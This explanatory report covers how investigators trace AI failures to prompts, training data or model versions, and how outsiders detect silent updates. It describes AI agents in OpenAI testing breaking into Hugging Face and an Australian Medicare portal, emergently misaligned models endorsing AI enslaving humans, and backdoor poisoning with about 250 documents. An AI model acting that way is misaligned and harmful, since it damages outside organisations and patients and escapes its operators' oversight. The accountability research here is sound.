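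Value the Markets' *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments* reports comments by Talia Ringer, a computer scientist, who guessed that xAI had quietly started using its next model, Grok 4, and thought a proper fix would probably need retraining. xAI's account contradicts her guess about Grok 4, but the model did come out on 9 July, one day after the antisemitic comments. The company also removed the old instructions and restructured the surrounding system, so if Grok behaved better afterwards, observers could not tell which of at least three changes was responsible.

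The *New York Times* ran a better test of the prompts, putting 41 political questions to Grok through the API, each time with a system prompt that xAI had previously used. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports that the answers changed with the prompts, and that a business version of Grok that runs without them was much more neutral. This confirms that xAI could shift Grok's politics a long way by editing its system prompt.

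By 11 July, more than half of Grok's answers had moved to the right, but about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion, according to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). Musk had complained that Grok was too "woke", so he presumably didn't want the leftward shift. A model's weights partly determine how far, and even in which direction, an instruction moves its answers.

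### Was it the code or the data?

In Grok's case the natural question is whether the instructions or the training caused the outburst, and there may be no single answer to it. Go back to the hospital's assistant and suppose that two things change in the same week. The vendor edits the code of the search step so that it fetches fewer leaflets, and the developer retrains the model on newer data that happens to include some bad medical advice. With plenty of leaflets, the model rarely falls back on the bad advice. With the old data, it has little bad advice to fall back on. These are invented complaint rates for the four possible combinations:

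| | Old training data | New training data |
|---|---|---|
| Old search code | 2% | 3% |
| New search code | 3% | 12% |

Together, the two changes raise the complaint rate by 10 percentage points, to 12%. If the vendor restores the old code, the rate drops to 3%, so the code seems to account for 9 of the 10 points. If the developer restores the old weights instead, the rate also drops to 3%, so the data seems to account for 9 points. Each company could run an honest rollback and attribute 9 points to one of the changes, but the two shares would add up to 18 points when the total increase was only 10.

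Testing each change on its own before release leads to the opposite mistake. The new code alone adds 1 point and so does the new data, which leaves 8 points that neither produces alone. OpenAI's changes to GPT-4o may have passed their separate tests for this reason. xAI's ablations cover only one column of the table, because xAI varied the instructions and kept the weights the same.

Failing to find a single cause doesn't show that several causes interacted. Tibo (2025), writing with OpenAI's Codex team in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, reported that they had found no single large problem behind complaints about Codex and suspected a combination of shifts in behaviour and smaller faults. The following January, an outside programmer, johnzfitch (2026), claimed in *Ghost in the Codex Machine* to have found a root cause that the team had missed, in code that had shipped since 1 October. If the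 programmer's own account is correct, part of what looked like a combination was an ordinary bug.

When the changes interact, developers can use the Shapley rule from game theory to divide the total effect among them. A change's share is the number of points it adds when the changes are made one at a time, averaged over all possible orders.

| Order | Credit to code | Credit to data |
|---|---|---|
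| Code first | 3 − 2 = 1 | 12 − 3 = 9 |
| Data first | 12 − 3 = 9 | 3 − 2 = 1 |
| Average | 5 | 5 |

Each change gets 5 of the 10 points. To calculate this, the investigator needs all four complaint rates, including those for two versions that patients may never have used. With ten changes, the calculation is feasible for lines in a prompt but not for changes to training like those in GPT-4o. It also gives a share only to each change as a whole, so finding which documents in the new data contributed takes different, statistical methods.

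The shares under the Shapley rule also depend on how people count the changes. Suppose the vendor's engineers made the code change as two separate edits, neither of which has any effect without the other. The assistant behaves as before, but there are now three changes and six possible orders. The data adds 9 points if it comes last and 1 point otherwise, so its share is (1 + 1 + 9) / 3, or about 3.7. The two edits get about 3.2 each, so the code's total share rises from 5 to about 6.3.

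The hospital doesn't need any of these numbers to fix its assistant, since undoing either change brings complaints down to 3%. It might need them if the vendor and the developer have to split the cost of compensating patients. The developer would then want to count two edits, and the vendor would want to count one.

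## Can a behaviour be traced to particular training data?

In the loan example, Bank B refused an applicant who earned 40. The bank can find out which of its past records was responsible by deleting them one at a time and rerunning the program.

| Deleted record | New cut-off θ | Applicant earning 40 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | refused |
| 25, defaulted | 45 | refused |
| 42, defaulted | (25 + 48) / 2 = 36.5 | accepted |
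| 48, repaid | (42 + 60) / 2 = 51 | refused |
| 60, repaid | 45 | refused |

Training-data attribution tries to estimate which training examples caused a model's output. The ideal test is leave-one-out retraining, which removes one example, retrains the model and checks whether the output changes. In the loan example, the applicant gets the loan only if the bank deletes the record of the borrower on 42 and retrains the model.

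Even the ideal test can miss a cause. If two borrowers on 42 had defaulted, deleting either record would leave the cut-off at 45, so the test would identify neither as a cause. The bank would have to delete both together to see the effect, and it would have no particular reason to try that pair. Language models have the same problem because text from the internet is full of near-copies. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how a small language model learned grammar, warns that sometimes only removing a whole group of sentences has a measurable effect.

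### The price of the ideal test

Bank B needs four quick reruns, but a developer with a million training documents would need a million training runs. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), a survey, points out that hardly anyone outside industry can afford to train some of the leading models even once. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* reports using 270 training runs to check its estimates for a model with 67 million weights.

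The comparison is also noisy. Developers start a network from random weights and shuffle its data, so two runs on the same data produce two different models. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) measured this by training five models with 300 million weights on 200 million tokens. Their losses had a standard deviation of about 0.008. Suppose that removing one document raises the loss by 0.001. For this to equal two standard errors, the developer needs m runs with the document and m runs without it, where

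2 × 0.008 × √(2/m) = 0.001

which gives m = 512. That's 1,024 training runs to measure the effect of one document, and most documents probably matter less than this one.

Averaging over retrained models can also hide a training point's effect. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which removing one training point hardly changed the retrained models' average prediction but made the models disagree with each other much more.

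Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, remove the randomness from training by fixing the starting weights and the order of the data. Retraining on the same data then gives exactly the same model, so if they remove some examples and retrain, any difference must come from the removal. This lets them ask what a document did to one particular model, rather than what it does to models on average. That is usually the better question for someone investigating a harmful answer, because one particular model gave that answer.

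### Estimating the effect without retraining

Influence functions are a way to estimate the result of leave-one-out retraining from a single trained model. Suppose that training minimises the average loss over n examples:

L(θ) = (1/n) × (ℓ₁(θ) + … + ℓₙ(θ))

At the minimum, the slope of L is zero. Removing example z takes away its share of the total, (1/n)ℓ(z), and leaves a slope of −(1/n)∇ℓ(z). The weights now have to move until the slope is zero again. If they move by a small amount δ, the slope changes by about Hδ, where H is the curvature of the average loss, meaning the rate at which its slope changes. So

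Hδ − (1/n)∇ℓ(z) ≈ 0, and therefore δ ≈ (1/n)H⁻¹∇ℓ(z)

A model with one weight, θ, shows this. We fit it to the numbers 1, 2 and 6 with the loss (θ − x)²/2 for each number x, so the best θ is their mean, 3. At that value, the gradient for the number 6 is 3 − 6 = −3, and the curvature is 1. The estimated shift from removing 6 is therefore (1/3) × (−3) = −1, which takes θ to 2. Refitting the model to 1 and 2 gives their mean, 1.5.

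The estimate of −1 falls short because it uses the curvature of all three examples. Without the 6, only two thirds of that curvature remains, and −1 divided by 2/3 gives the correct shift of −1.5. With a thousand examples instead of three, the error would be about 0.1% of the shift.

A large network has a lot of data too, but it breaks the assumptions behind the formula. The loss may have no single minimum. In the network with one neuron from earlier, every pair of positive weights whose product is 6 gives the same outputs. Moving between those pairs doesn't change the loss, so the curvature in that direction is zero and the formula would have to divide by zero. Developers also usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, so the slope isn't zero, though the formula assumes it is. And H has a row and a column for every weight. For the smallest version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model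 from 2019 with 124 million weights, H would have about 15 quadrillion entries, so researchers have to approximate it.

Researchers usually handle flat directions by damping, which means adding a constant λ to the curvature. With λ = 0.5, the estimated shift for the three numbers becomes −1/1.5 ≈ −0.67, and the estimate for θ is 2.33, even further from 1.5. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) shows that damped estimates approximate what would happen if the model had to do worse on one example while staying close to its current weights and predictions, which is different from leave-one-out retraining.

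Koh and Liang brought influence functions from statistics to modern machine learning in 2017. Grosse and colleagues applied a damped version to language models with up to 52 billion weights in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), but nobody could check the results by retraining models of that size.

### How close do the best methods come?

Researchers can check newer methods on smaller models by removing random sets of examples, retraining the model each time, and comparing the real changes in loss with the predicted ones. The score is a rank correlation, so 1 means the method ranked the changes correctly and 0 means it did no better than chance.

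MAGIC, the method of Ilyas and Engstrom, works backwards through a recorded training run. At each step it calculates how the final loss would have changed if each example had counted slightly less. They tested it on the fine-tuning of Gemma-2B, a Google model with about two billion weights, where older methods, including the one Grosse and colleagues used, did no better than guessing. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, checked MAGIC again with 300 retrained models, but Ilyas is a co-author, so this wasn't an independent replication. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *dattri-LLM*, removed single passages instead of random sets and found that another method, AdamW-influence, did about as well as MAGIC. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, trained models from scratch on a mixture of web text and arithmetic to try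 to trace a whole training run.

| Test | Training that the method traced | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and Engstrom, Gemma-2B | Fine-tuning | 0.97 |
| Chen and colleagues, 92 million weights | Fine-tuning on 2,048 passages | 0.995 |
| Liu and colleagues, GPT-2 | 16 steps on 512 passages | 0.845 (MAGIC: 0.833) |
| Lee and colleagues, 152 million weights | Stretches of 100 steps | 0.86–0.99 |
| Lee and colleagues, 86 million weights | The whole run of 30,518 steps | 0.17–0.22 |

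The high scores all come from short stretches of training. Over the whole run, the quantity that MAGIC carries backwards grew by 0.4–0.5% per step. At that rate it would increase by a factor of more than 10⁵², and 44.7% of the scores were too large for the computer to represent. When the researchers capped its growth, all the scores were finite, but the predictions were statistically indistinguishable from chance.

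The amount of computing required is a problem even for short training runs. Tracing one answer with MAGIC takes three to five times as much computing as the training itself. When Chen and colleagues tried to trace 500 answers with only 100 backward passes, their best score on the language model fell from 0.995 to 0.55.

The scores also apply only to a single training run. When Lee and colleagues trained on the same blocks of text with a different random seed, batch size or optimiser, the new ranking of the blocks was almost uncorrelated with the old one (between −0.01 and 0.09). *f-INE* (2025) had already shown that the scores from several older methods changed when researchers only shuffled the data. A document that appears most responsible for a behaviour in one run may therefore have an unremarkable score in the next.

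Results for whole categories of data were much more reliable. When Lee and colleagues removed one category of the arithmetic data, worked examples, from a stage of training, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 when they removed the same amount of data at random. The worked examples had the same format as the test, which probably explains part of the difference. Still, a developer can say with some confidence which kind of data taught a model a skill, even if it can't identify the specific documents.

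Behaviour is harder to trace to particular data when a system learns in use, because each example also affects the data that come later. Suppose Cursor wants to know how one rejected suggestion changed its Tab model. Without that rejection, Tab might have made different suggestions the next day, and users would have accepted or rejected those instead. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) points out that deleting one entry from the log and replaying the rest leaves out this effect.

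### Matching text doesn't show a cause

An approach that needs much less computation is to search the training data for text the model produced. OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, does this for the institute's open OLMo models. It looks for long word-for-word matches between a response and the training data, and shows the user the matching documents within seconds. Its developers warn users not to treat a match as the cause of the response.

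Suppose the hospital's assistant tells a patient to stop a tablet three days before surgery, and a search finds the same sentence in an old forum post. The model may have learned the advice from that post, but it may also have learned it from a thousand other pages that worded it differently. In that case, it would have written the sentence even without the post.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested how much a model's knowledge of a fact depends on training sentences that contain both names the fact links, such as Warsaw and Poland. They trained a model on Wikipedia, and it knew roughly 660 of the 3,221 facts for which the two names appeared together at least ten times. When they trained it again without the sentences that contained both names, and without many that contained only one, it lost 261 of the facts it had known. For most of the facts the model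 knew, a search for both names would therefore have found sentences that the model did not need in order to learn the fact.

Influence functions didn't find the expected sentences very often either. For the facts that the model did lose, at most 26% of the ten highest-ranked sentences contained both names. With the method that the researchers examined most closely, 66% contained only one of the two, such as a sentence about Paris that never mentions France. These sentences may still be relevant, because training on a lot of text about Paris may make the model more likely to give it as an answer.

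Attribution works better when someone has deliberately planted the training data that causes a behaviour. *DATE-LM* (2025) describes a test in which researchers added false statements to the training data, for instance by replacing Italy with Canada. They ranked the examples with several attribution methods, removed the top ten for each name, and retrained the model. It then repeated the falsehoods less often than a model retrained without examples chosen by simpler methods.

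### Security holes and bad character

Training data on one subject can change a model's answers on others, unlike in the planted-fact test, where the false statement and the false answer were about the same thing. Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security hole, without mentioning the hole. On eight selected questions about other subjects, the fine-tuned model gave malicious answers about 20% of the time, for instance that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o didn't do this.

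A reviewer who inspected the 6,000 examples could have found the security holes and predicted that the model would write insecure code. No example mentioned enslaving anyone, so reading the data or searching it for matching text would not have warned the reviewer about the model's other behaviour.

The researchers also trained a model on a version of the data in which the assistant's code was just as insecure but the users asked for it, saying they needed it for a computer security class. That model didn't become malicious. Apparently the assistant's deception of its users in the original data made the difference. A reviewer who looked only at the code would have seen no difference between the two datasets.

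The 20% figure applies to eight questions that the researchers picked, and the effect was weaker in most of the other models they tried. Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect using bad medical advice instead of code, in models with as few as half a billion weights. A vendor that fine-tunes a hospital assistant on careless answers about medication might therefore also change how it behaves on other subjects.

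### Traits hidden in numbers

In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from training data in which even an expert reviewer would find nothing wrong. Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, told one model, the teacher, that it loved a certain animal and had it continue lists of random numbers. They filtered the output so that only numbers remained, then fine-tuned a second model, the student, on them. In one experiment, a student's chance of naming the owl as its favourite animal rose from 12% to 60%. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) gives "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" as an example of how far the trait can spread into a student's style.

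An invented model with a single weight, w, shows how this can happen. Its preference for the number 7 is w, and its preference for cats is 2w. The teacher has w = 0.6, and the student starts at w = 0.5. Training the student to copy the teacher's numbers raises its w to 0.6, which also raises its preference for cats from 1.0 to 1.2, although the training data contained only numbers. If the model used separate weights for numbers and cats, the same training would not change its preference for cats.

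This fits Cloud and colleagues' finding that the trait generally didn't pass between models that had started from different weights. But many developers train new models on the output of related older ones. OpenAI could find the goblins in its fine-tuning data by searching for the word, but searching a list of numbers for "cat" would find no matches.

Leave-one-out retraining could still trace the trait to the dataset as a whole. If a developer trained the student without the teacher's numbers, the trait wouldn't appear. But the developer couldn't usefully trace the trait to one list, because thousands of lists presumably each push the weights slightly in the same direction.

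Other researchers have reproduced the effect in Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google. But *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by freezing the original weights and training a small set of additional ones. If that's correct, developers that adjust all of a model's weights may have less to worry about. Outsiders can't check whether LoRA explains the effect in the OpenAI models used in the original experiments, because the company doesn't publish the details of its fine-tuning service.

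### A few hundred documents among millions

Data poisoning is the deliberate insertion of harmful examples into training data. A common aim is to create a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally until a prompt contains a trigger phrase. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 250 poisoned documents were enough at every model size tested, from 600 million weights trained on 6 billion tokens to 13 billion weights trained on 260 billion. Many people had assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the data, which would make large models hard to poison. In the main experiments, the trigger made the models produce gibberish.

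An inspector who checked a sample of the data would almost certainly miss these documents. If the average document has 1,000 tokens, the largest dataset contains 260 million documents, and fewer than one in a million is poisoned. Reading 10,000 documents at random would give the inspector about a 1% chance of finding a poisoned one. Ordinary tests wouldn't reveal the backdoor either, unless a tester happened to type the trigger.

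Attribution methods can't help at this stage either, because they need a bad output to trace and the model hasn't produced one yet. Once someone discovers the trigger, however, a text search for the phrase might find all 250 documents. The simplest method could therefore work best here, though it would be useless against a trait hidden in numbers.

Gibberish is a fairly harmless result, and these experiments don't show that 250 documents could plant a subtler behaviour, such as giving dangerous medical advice about one drug. The largest model tested was also small by current standards, with about a thirtieth as many weights as the largest *K2-Horizon* model. But Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning data, which an operator may well collect itself.

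### What can an operator establish without the data?

The hospital that rents its assistant can't retrain the underlying model, calculate influence scores or search the training data. It can still learn something about the cause, though not which document is responsible, if the vendor tries the same prompt, leaflets and questions with models from several developers. If only one model keeps telling patients to stop the tablet after three days, the cause probably lies in that model's training or its developer's safety systems. If they all do, the advice may be common on the web, where most developers get much of their data.

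The hospital can also test whether a particular text was in a model's training data. It might switch off the search step and give the model the first half of an oddly worded sentence from one of the hospital's leaflets. If the model completes the sentence word for word, the leaflet or a copy of it was probably in the training data. This doesn't show that the leaflet caused any other answer. If the model fails, the hospital learns little, since models can't reproduce most of their training text.

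The hospital could also train an open model on the documents it suspects. If that model starts to give the same bad advice, documents like these can cause it, but the hospital still won't know whether the rented model was trained on them.

An operator that has fine-tuned a model itself is in a much better position. Suppose the vendor trained the assistant on 2,000 old chats. It should first ask the original model, before fine-tuning, the same question. If that model gives the same bad advice, the chats can't be its only source. If it doesn't, the vendor can retrain without the chats about surgery, then without those about medication, and so on. Each run takes fairly little compute, and the vendor can repeat it a few times to check that any difference isn't noise.

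For faults that come from earlier training, the hospital has to ask the developer. Asking what happened when the developer retrained a smaller model without a whole category of data, such as health forums, would be more useful than asking for a list of the documents responsible. Lee and colleagues' results suggest that another run on the same data could produce a completely different list.

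## Can anyone tell which version acted and what it did?

If an AI assistant gives a hospital bad advice, the hospital has to know which version of the model was running before it can ask the developer why. The model's weights, prompt and safety filters can change while the product's name stays the same. Even staff who know about an update may not know what it changed.

### A doctor who learned the old version

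The philosopher Joshua Hatherley introduced the term "update opacity" in 2025. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) adopts his definition, under which update opacity occurs when experts who inspect a system cannot say why its current version gives a different output from the previous version for the same input.

If retraining raises the cut-off in Bank A's loan program from 30 to 39, anyone who has both cut-offs can explain why the bank now refuses an applicant whose figure is 35. Two versions of a neural network are harder to compare because they can differ in billions of weights, none of which means anything by itself.

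Ferrario and Hatherley describe a hypothetical emergency department with a system that reads brain scans and patient details, then recommends treating a stroke patient on site, transferring the patient to a specialist centre, or waiting and checking again. Doctors have no time to question it, so they rely on what they have learned about it in eight months of use. Then the hospital's scanners get new firmware, and the developer retrains the model on recent cases. The retrained model is slightly more accurate overall, but it recommends transfers more often than before for some elderly patients with moderate stroke scores.

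These are invented figures for 100 such patients, 20 of whom need a transfer:

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Transfers recommended | 25 | 40 |
| Necessary transfers among them | 18 (72%) | 19 (48%) |
| Necessary transfers missed | 2 | 1 |

The new version misses fewer patients, so the developer can reasonably call it an improvement. But a doctor who has learned to follow its transfer recommendations will now transfer 21 patients unnecessarily instead of 7. If she notices the extra transfers and doesn't know why they are happening, she may start to overrule the system, including when it is right.

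A doctor may be unable to find out how a system she uses has changed in ways that affect her work. The developer may have overwritten the old version and kept no record of how it behaved, or the IT department may have documentation that a doctor on night duty can't get. Even if she is told about an update, a message that overnight retraining shifted the model's weights doesn't help her treat a patient. Ferrario and Hatherley warn that announcing every change would make the few that matter easy to miss. They propose that developers disclose an update when the system's measured behaviour has changed by more than a set threshold.

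On a strict reading of the definition, almost every update to a neural network is opaque, because nobody can fully explain either version's output, let alone the difference between them. Ferrario and Hatherley ask only that a user understand the change well enough to describe it and act on it. They suggest a notice on the triage screen that transfer recommendations for patients over 75 may differ from before. A doctor who reads this knows what changed, though not really why, and can look more carefully at older patients' scans. That may be all she needs to use the system safely, but an investigator deciding whether the retraining was careless would need more.

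Four days after the update, a junior doctor in the same hypothetical hospital follows the system's recommendation to wait, and the patient gets worse. The developer can show that the system stayed within its approved limits, and the hospital can show that it trained its staff when it introduced the system, but neither can show that this doctor knew about the change.

Doctors can also misjudge a system that wasn't updated that day, because two copies can behave differently at the same time. Hatherley treats this separately from change over time. The copies may learn from different local data, receive updates on different dates, or run in different setups. A doctor who moves between two hospitals may trust the second hospital's copy because of what she learned at the first.

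Rented language models also differ from host to host. Abraham and Bucknall found that Azure OpenAI applies content filters by default that OpenAI's own API doesn't have. Together AI serves OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b in a compressed four-bit format, while Groq serves the same model at a precision it doesn't disclose. So an investigator needs to know the host as well as the model and the date.

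### One name, ten releases

A snapshot is one fixed version of a model's weights, and an alias is a name that can point to different snapshots over time. For example, the alias deepseek-chat has been available since May 2024, and the model behind it went through ten documented releases in nineteen months.

DeepSeek recorded these changes in its release notes, so a customer who read them could have found out. Abraham and Bucknall call a change a silent update only if it materially affects what users get and the provider doesn't publicly disclose it. The change doesn't have to involve the model's weights. For example, an undisclosed switch to a stricter safety classifier would count.

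They scored nine companies that sell access to their own models, using 29 questions worth up to 37 points. The mean was 16.4, with OpenAI highest at 23 and Meta lowest at 8. The answers to individual questions are more informative than the totals:

| What the provider offers | Providers out of nine |
|---|---|
| Model names with a version or date | 9 |
| Safety results with numbers | 7 |
| A documented way to request one fixed snapshot | 5 |
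| A list of which snapshot each alias points to | 2 |
| Safety results that name the exact snapshot tested | 1, in part |
| A way for outsiders to verify that the tested snapshot is the one in service | 0 |

Most of these companies evidently test their models, but a customer can't connect the results to the model that answers a request. In its system card for GPT-5, OpenAI reports results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". Its API offers snapshots with names such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, and OpenAI doesn't say in the card which of them it tested.

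Anthropic comes closest to letting customers tell which version of a model acted. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.7 says the company ran its evaluations on the final released snapshot, which customers can request by a fixed name. However, some results on dangerous capabilities are the highest scores from several internal snapshots, including ones without safeguards, so they don't all describe the released model. Customers also have to trust Anthropic that the name always refers to the same weights, prompt and classifiers. A chatbot's version is even harder to identify, because none of the seven providers that run both an API and a chatbot disclose which snapshot the chatbot uses.

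One person did all the scoring. A co-author checked whether the evidence supported each score, but nobody scored the companies independently a second time, so it's unclear how closely two raters would have agreed. This affects the totals more than the zeros in the table, because one counterexample would overturn a zero and Abraham and Bucknall searched for counterexamples. The scores also cover only what companies make public, so a provider with excellent internal records could still get a low score.

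A better identifier already exists. Replicate, one of the seven hosts in the study, names each deployment by a content hash, a short code that a program calculates from the contents of a file. In a toy version, the program multiplies each number by its position and adds the results. A file with the weights 3, 1 and 4 gets

3 × 1 + 1 × 2 + 4 × 3 = 17

and changing the middle weight to 2 gives 19. Plenty of other files would also get 17, but real hash functions make it practically impossible to find two files with the same code. If a hospital writes down the hash when it tests a model on Replicate, it can later request that exact deployment, and a different hash would show that something had changed. The hospital still has to trust Replicate to run the file that the hash belongs to. The hash also doesn't cover anything the hospital's vendor adds outside that deployment, such as leaflets.

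### Detecting a change from outside

A customer who can't identify a version by name can compare the system's behaviour at two times. An early example is *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?*, a 2023 paper by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou. Abraham and Bucknall cite it among the studies that observed models changing while in use. OpenAI has replaced ChatGPT's models many times since, but making the comparison still involves the same statistical problem.

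Suppose the hospital's vendor sends its assistant a random sample of prompts in March and another from the same pool in June, and counts the refusals. The model draws its answers at random, so the two counts will probably differ even if nothing has changed. In a two-sample test, the vendor starts by assuming that both sets of answers come from the same distribution. It rejects this assumption only if chance alone would produce such a large gap less than 5% of the time.

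If the true refusal rate has risen from 4% to 6%, the number of prompts the vendor needs for each version is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.04 × 0.96 + 0.06 × 0.94) / (0.06 − 0.04)² ≈ 1,860

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of detecting the rise. The vendor can expect about 74 refusals in March and 112 in June. With only 200 prompts per version, it could expect 8 and 12, and it would detect the rise only about 15% of the time. So a vendor that tries a couple of hundred prompts after each update and finds no significant difference has learned very little about changes of this size.

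Some APIs also report the probability that the model gave each token, which lets testers detect small changes with far fewer prompts. Suppose the probability that an answer starts with "yes" drops from 0.70 to 0.68. A tester would need about 8,400 prompts per version to detect the drop by counting answers, but may need only a few by reading the probability, provided that it doesn't fluctuate much for other reasons.

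*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) used such probabilities to check 189 endpoints, the addresses at which ten providers served models, every hour for more than four months. At the usual 5% significance level, that many checks would produce more than 200 false alarms a day, so the researchers reported a change only when their measure was at least 12 standard deviations above an endpoint's running average and also large in absolute terms. This strict threshold probably made them miss small changes, and they had no list of real changes to check their results against. When they asked some of the providers about suspected changes, Lambda and Nebius AI replied that they could not share details. Nebius AI added that it made changes regularly.

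Even a test that correctly detects a change doesn't identify what changed. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) defines the task as deciding whether a model's weights are the same at two times. But its list of possible changes includes a new system prompt, which doesn't change the weights. An outside tester sees only that the distribution of answers has changed.

A customer may also want to know whether a host is serving the model it advertises. If the weights are public, the customer can run a copy and compare. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) presents a test that needs one answer from the host for each prompt and many from the customer's own copy. The customer scores all the answers and ranks them. With 99 answers from the copy and one from the host, the host's answer is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 if the models are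 the same. If the host's answers repeatedly rank near the bottom, the host is probably serving a different model.

A dishonest host can make a substitution harder to detect by using a cheaper model for only some requests. Suppose the right model refuses 4% of prompts, the cheaper one refuses 6%, and the host uses the cheaper one for a tenth of requests. The overall refusal rate is then 4.2%, and a customer who counts refusals needs about 154,000 prompts per sample, compared with 1,860 if the cheaper model answered every request. The host might also recognise test prompts and send them to the right model, so the paper calls for prompts that look like ordinary traffic. Researchers are still working on cheaper tests. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) describes one for services that pass customers' requests on to a model.

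Contracts can discourage this kind of testing. Abraham and Bucknall count six of the nine providers as restricting benchmarking, but only Cohere does so expressly. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader terms about competing products that could plausibly cover benchmarking. In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under a clause of this kind, and press reports mentioned benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. Providers are unlikely to enforce these terms against a hospital that checks its own assistant, but an outside group might consult a lawyer before publishing a comparison.

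### When did OpenAI know what its agents had done?

When a system can act as well as answer questions, its operator needs to know both which version was running and what it did. An agent is a model that uses tools to work through a task by itself. In two incidents in 2026, agents that OpenAI was training or testing broke into other organisations' systems, and OpenAI found out only afterwards.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare statistics portal |
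|---|---|---|
| Agents got in | 11–13 July | 19 June |
| OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible | 20 July | By 12 August |
| Affected organisation knew of the break-in | By 16 July | After OpenAI's email of 10 September |
| Time from entry to OpenAI's knowledge | 9 days | Up to 54 days |

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, itself noticed the break-in. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI attributes much of the activity to an unreleased research model and says GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved. The research model had no public snapshot, so outsiders couldn't have matched it to one.

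Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, uses a talk by OpenAI to reconstruct how the company connected an attack on its own infrastructure to one on Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents had already caused an outage inside the company on 4 July, which staff dealt with. When Hugging Face announced on 16 July that AI agents had attacked it, OpenAI asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI. Three days later OpenAI identified an attack on its own infrastructure and began to investigate. On 20 July it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials it had found while investigating. Hugging Face had already cancelled them because the attackers had used them, and OpenAI realised only then that the two attacks were the same incident.

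In the Medicare case, an agent working on a question about medical spending got into a statistics portal of Australia's national health insurance system. ACS's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives the dates from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Four weeks later, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, which runs the portal, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff there found the email the following afternoon.

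OpenAI must have had some record of the June run, or it couldn't have found it in August. Records of what agents do are therefore not enough if nobody checks them. Checking is hard at this scale, since a program that wrongly flags one run in 100,000 would raise 10,000 false alarms for every billion runs. But faster detection seems possible. After OpenAI began to monitor training runs in real time, it told the government of New South Wales about another break-in within 48 hours, according to The News' *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks*. This single case doesn't show how many others the monitoring missed.

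The delay in telling Australia had a different cause, since OpenAI already knew about the Medicare incident but took four weeks to report it. The company apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later told a parliamentary inquiry that it was "better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

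OpenAI said in its email that its review had found no evidence that the model accessed patients' records. The strength of that assurance depends on how complete OpenAI's records were. On 18 September, Services Australia's security team was still going through the agency's own logs to check that the agent had done no more than OpenAI said.

### What a log has to contain

A useful log lets an investigator reconstruct what a system did and test the possible causes. For the hospital's assistant, which told a patient to stop a blood thinner three days before surgery, the log needs to cover the terms in the formula y ~ p_θ(y | s, r, m, x) and the parts of the product around the model.

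| Entry | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| Request number and time | Which records at other companies belong to this conversation? |
| Host, snapshot and numerical precision (θ) | Had the model changed since the hospital tested it? |
| Decisions by routers and safety classifiers | Did a different model answer? |
| Full system prompt (s) | Did the vendor ask for short, confident answers? |
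| Retrieved passages, with their versions (r) | Did the search step fetch the wrong leaflet? |
| Notes read from memory (m) | Did the advice come from another patient's chat? |
| The patient's messages (x) | What exactly did the patient ask? |
| Sampling settings and the full answer (y) | Was this a rare draw? |
| Each tool call, its result and the account it used | What did the system do outside the conversation? |

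With these entries, the vendor can restore the conditions and ask the question a thousand times. If about ten answers tell the patient to stop after three days, the patient got an answer that the system gives about once in a hundred tries. If nearly all do, the vendor can swap in the right leaflet or remove a line from the prompt and see whether the advice changes.

The log needs to include the answer itself because nobody can count on reproducing it later. Setting the temperature to zero or fixing the random seed reduces the variation between runs, but only while the same snapshot is in service, as Abraham and Bucknall point out. Anthropic, for example, retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API in April 2026, while AWS Bedrock listed it until September. Once every host has withdrawn a closed model, a customer can no longer run the snapshot named in the log. The log also needs to include tool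 results, because a web page that an agent read in June may have changed by August.

No single company has all of these entries, because the vendor, host and developer each run a different part of the product. They need a shared request number to match their entries, much as the credentials connected OpenAI's investigation with Hugging Face's. They also need one time standard. When the agent entered the Medicare portal, it was 18 June in the United States and 19 June in Australia, so someone who searched both organisations' logs for the same date could have missed it. A patient who sues might still need a court to make the companies hand over their entries.

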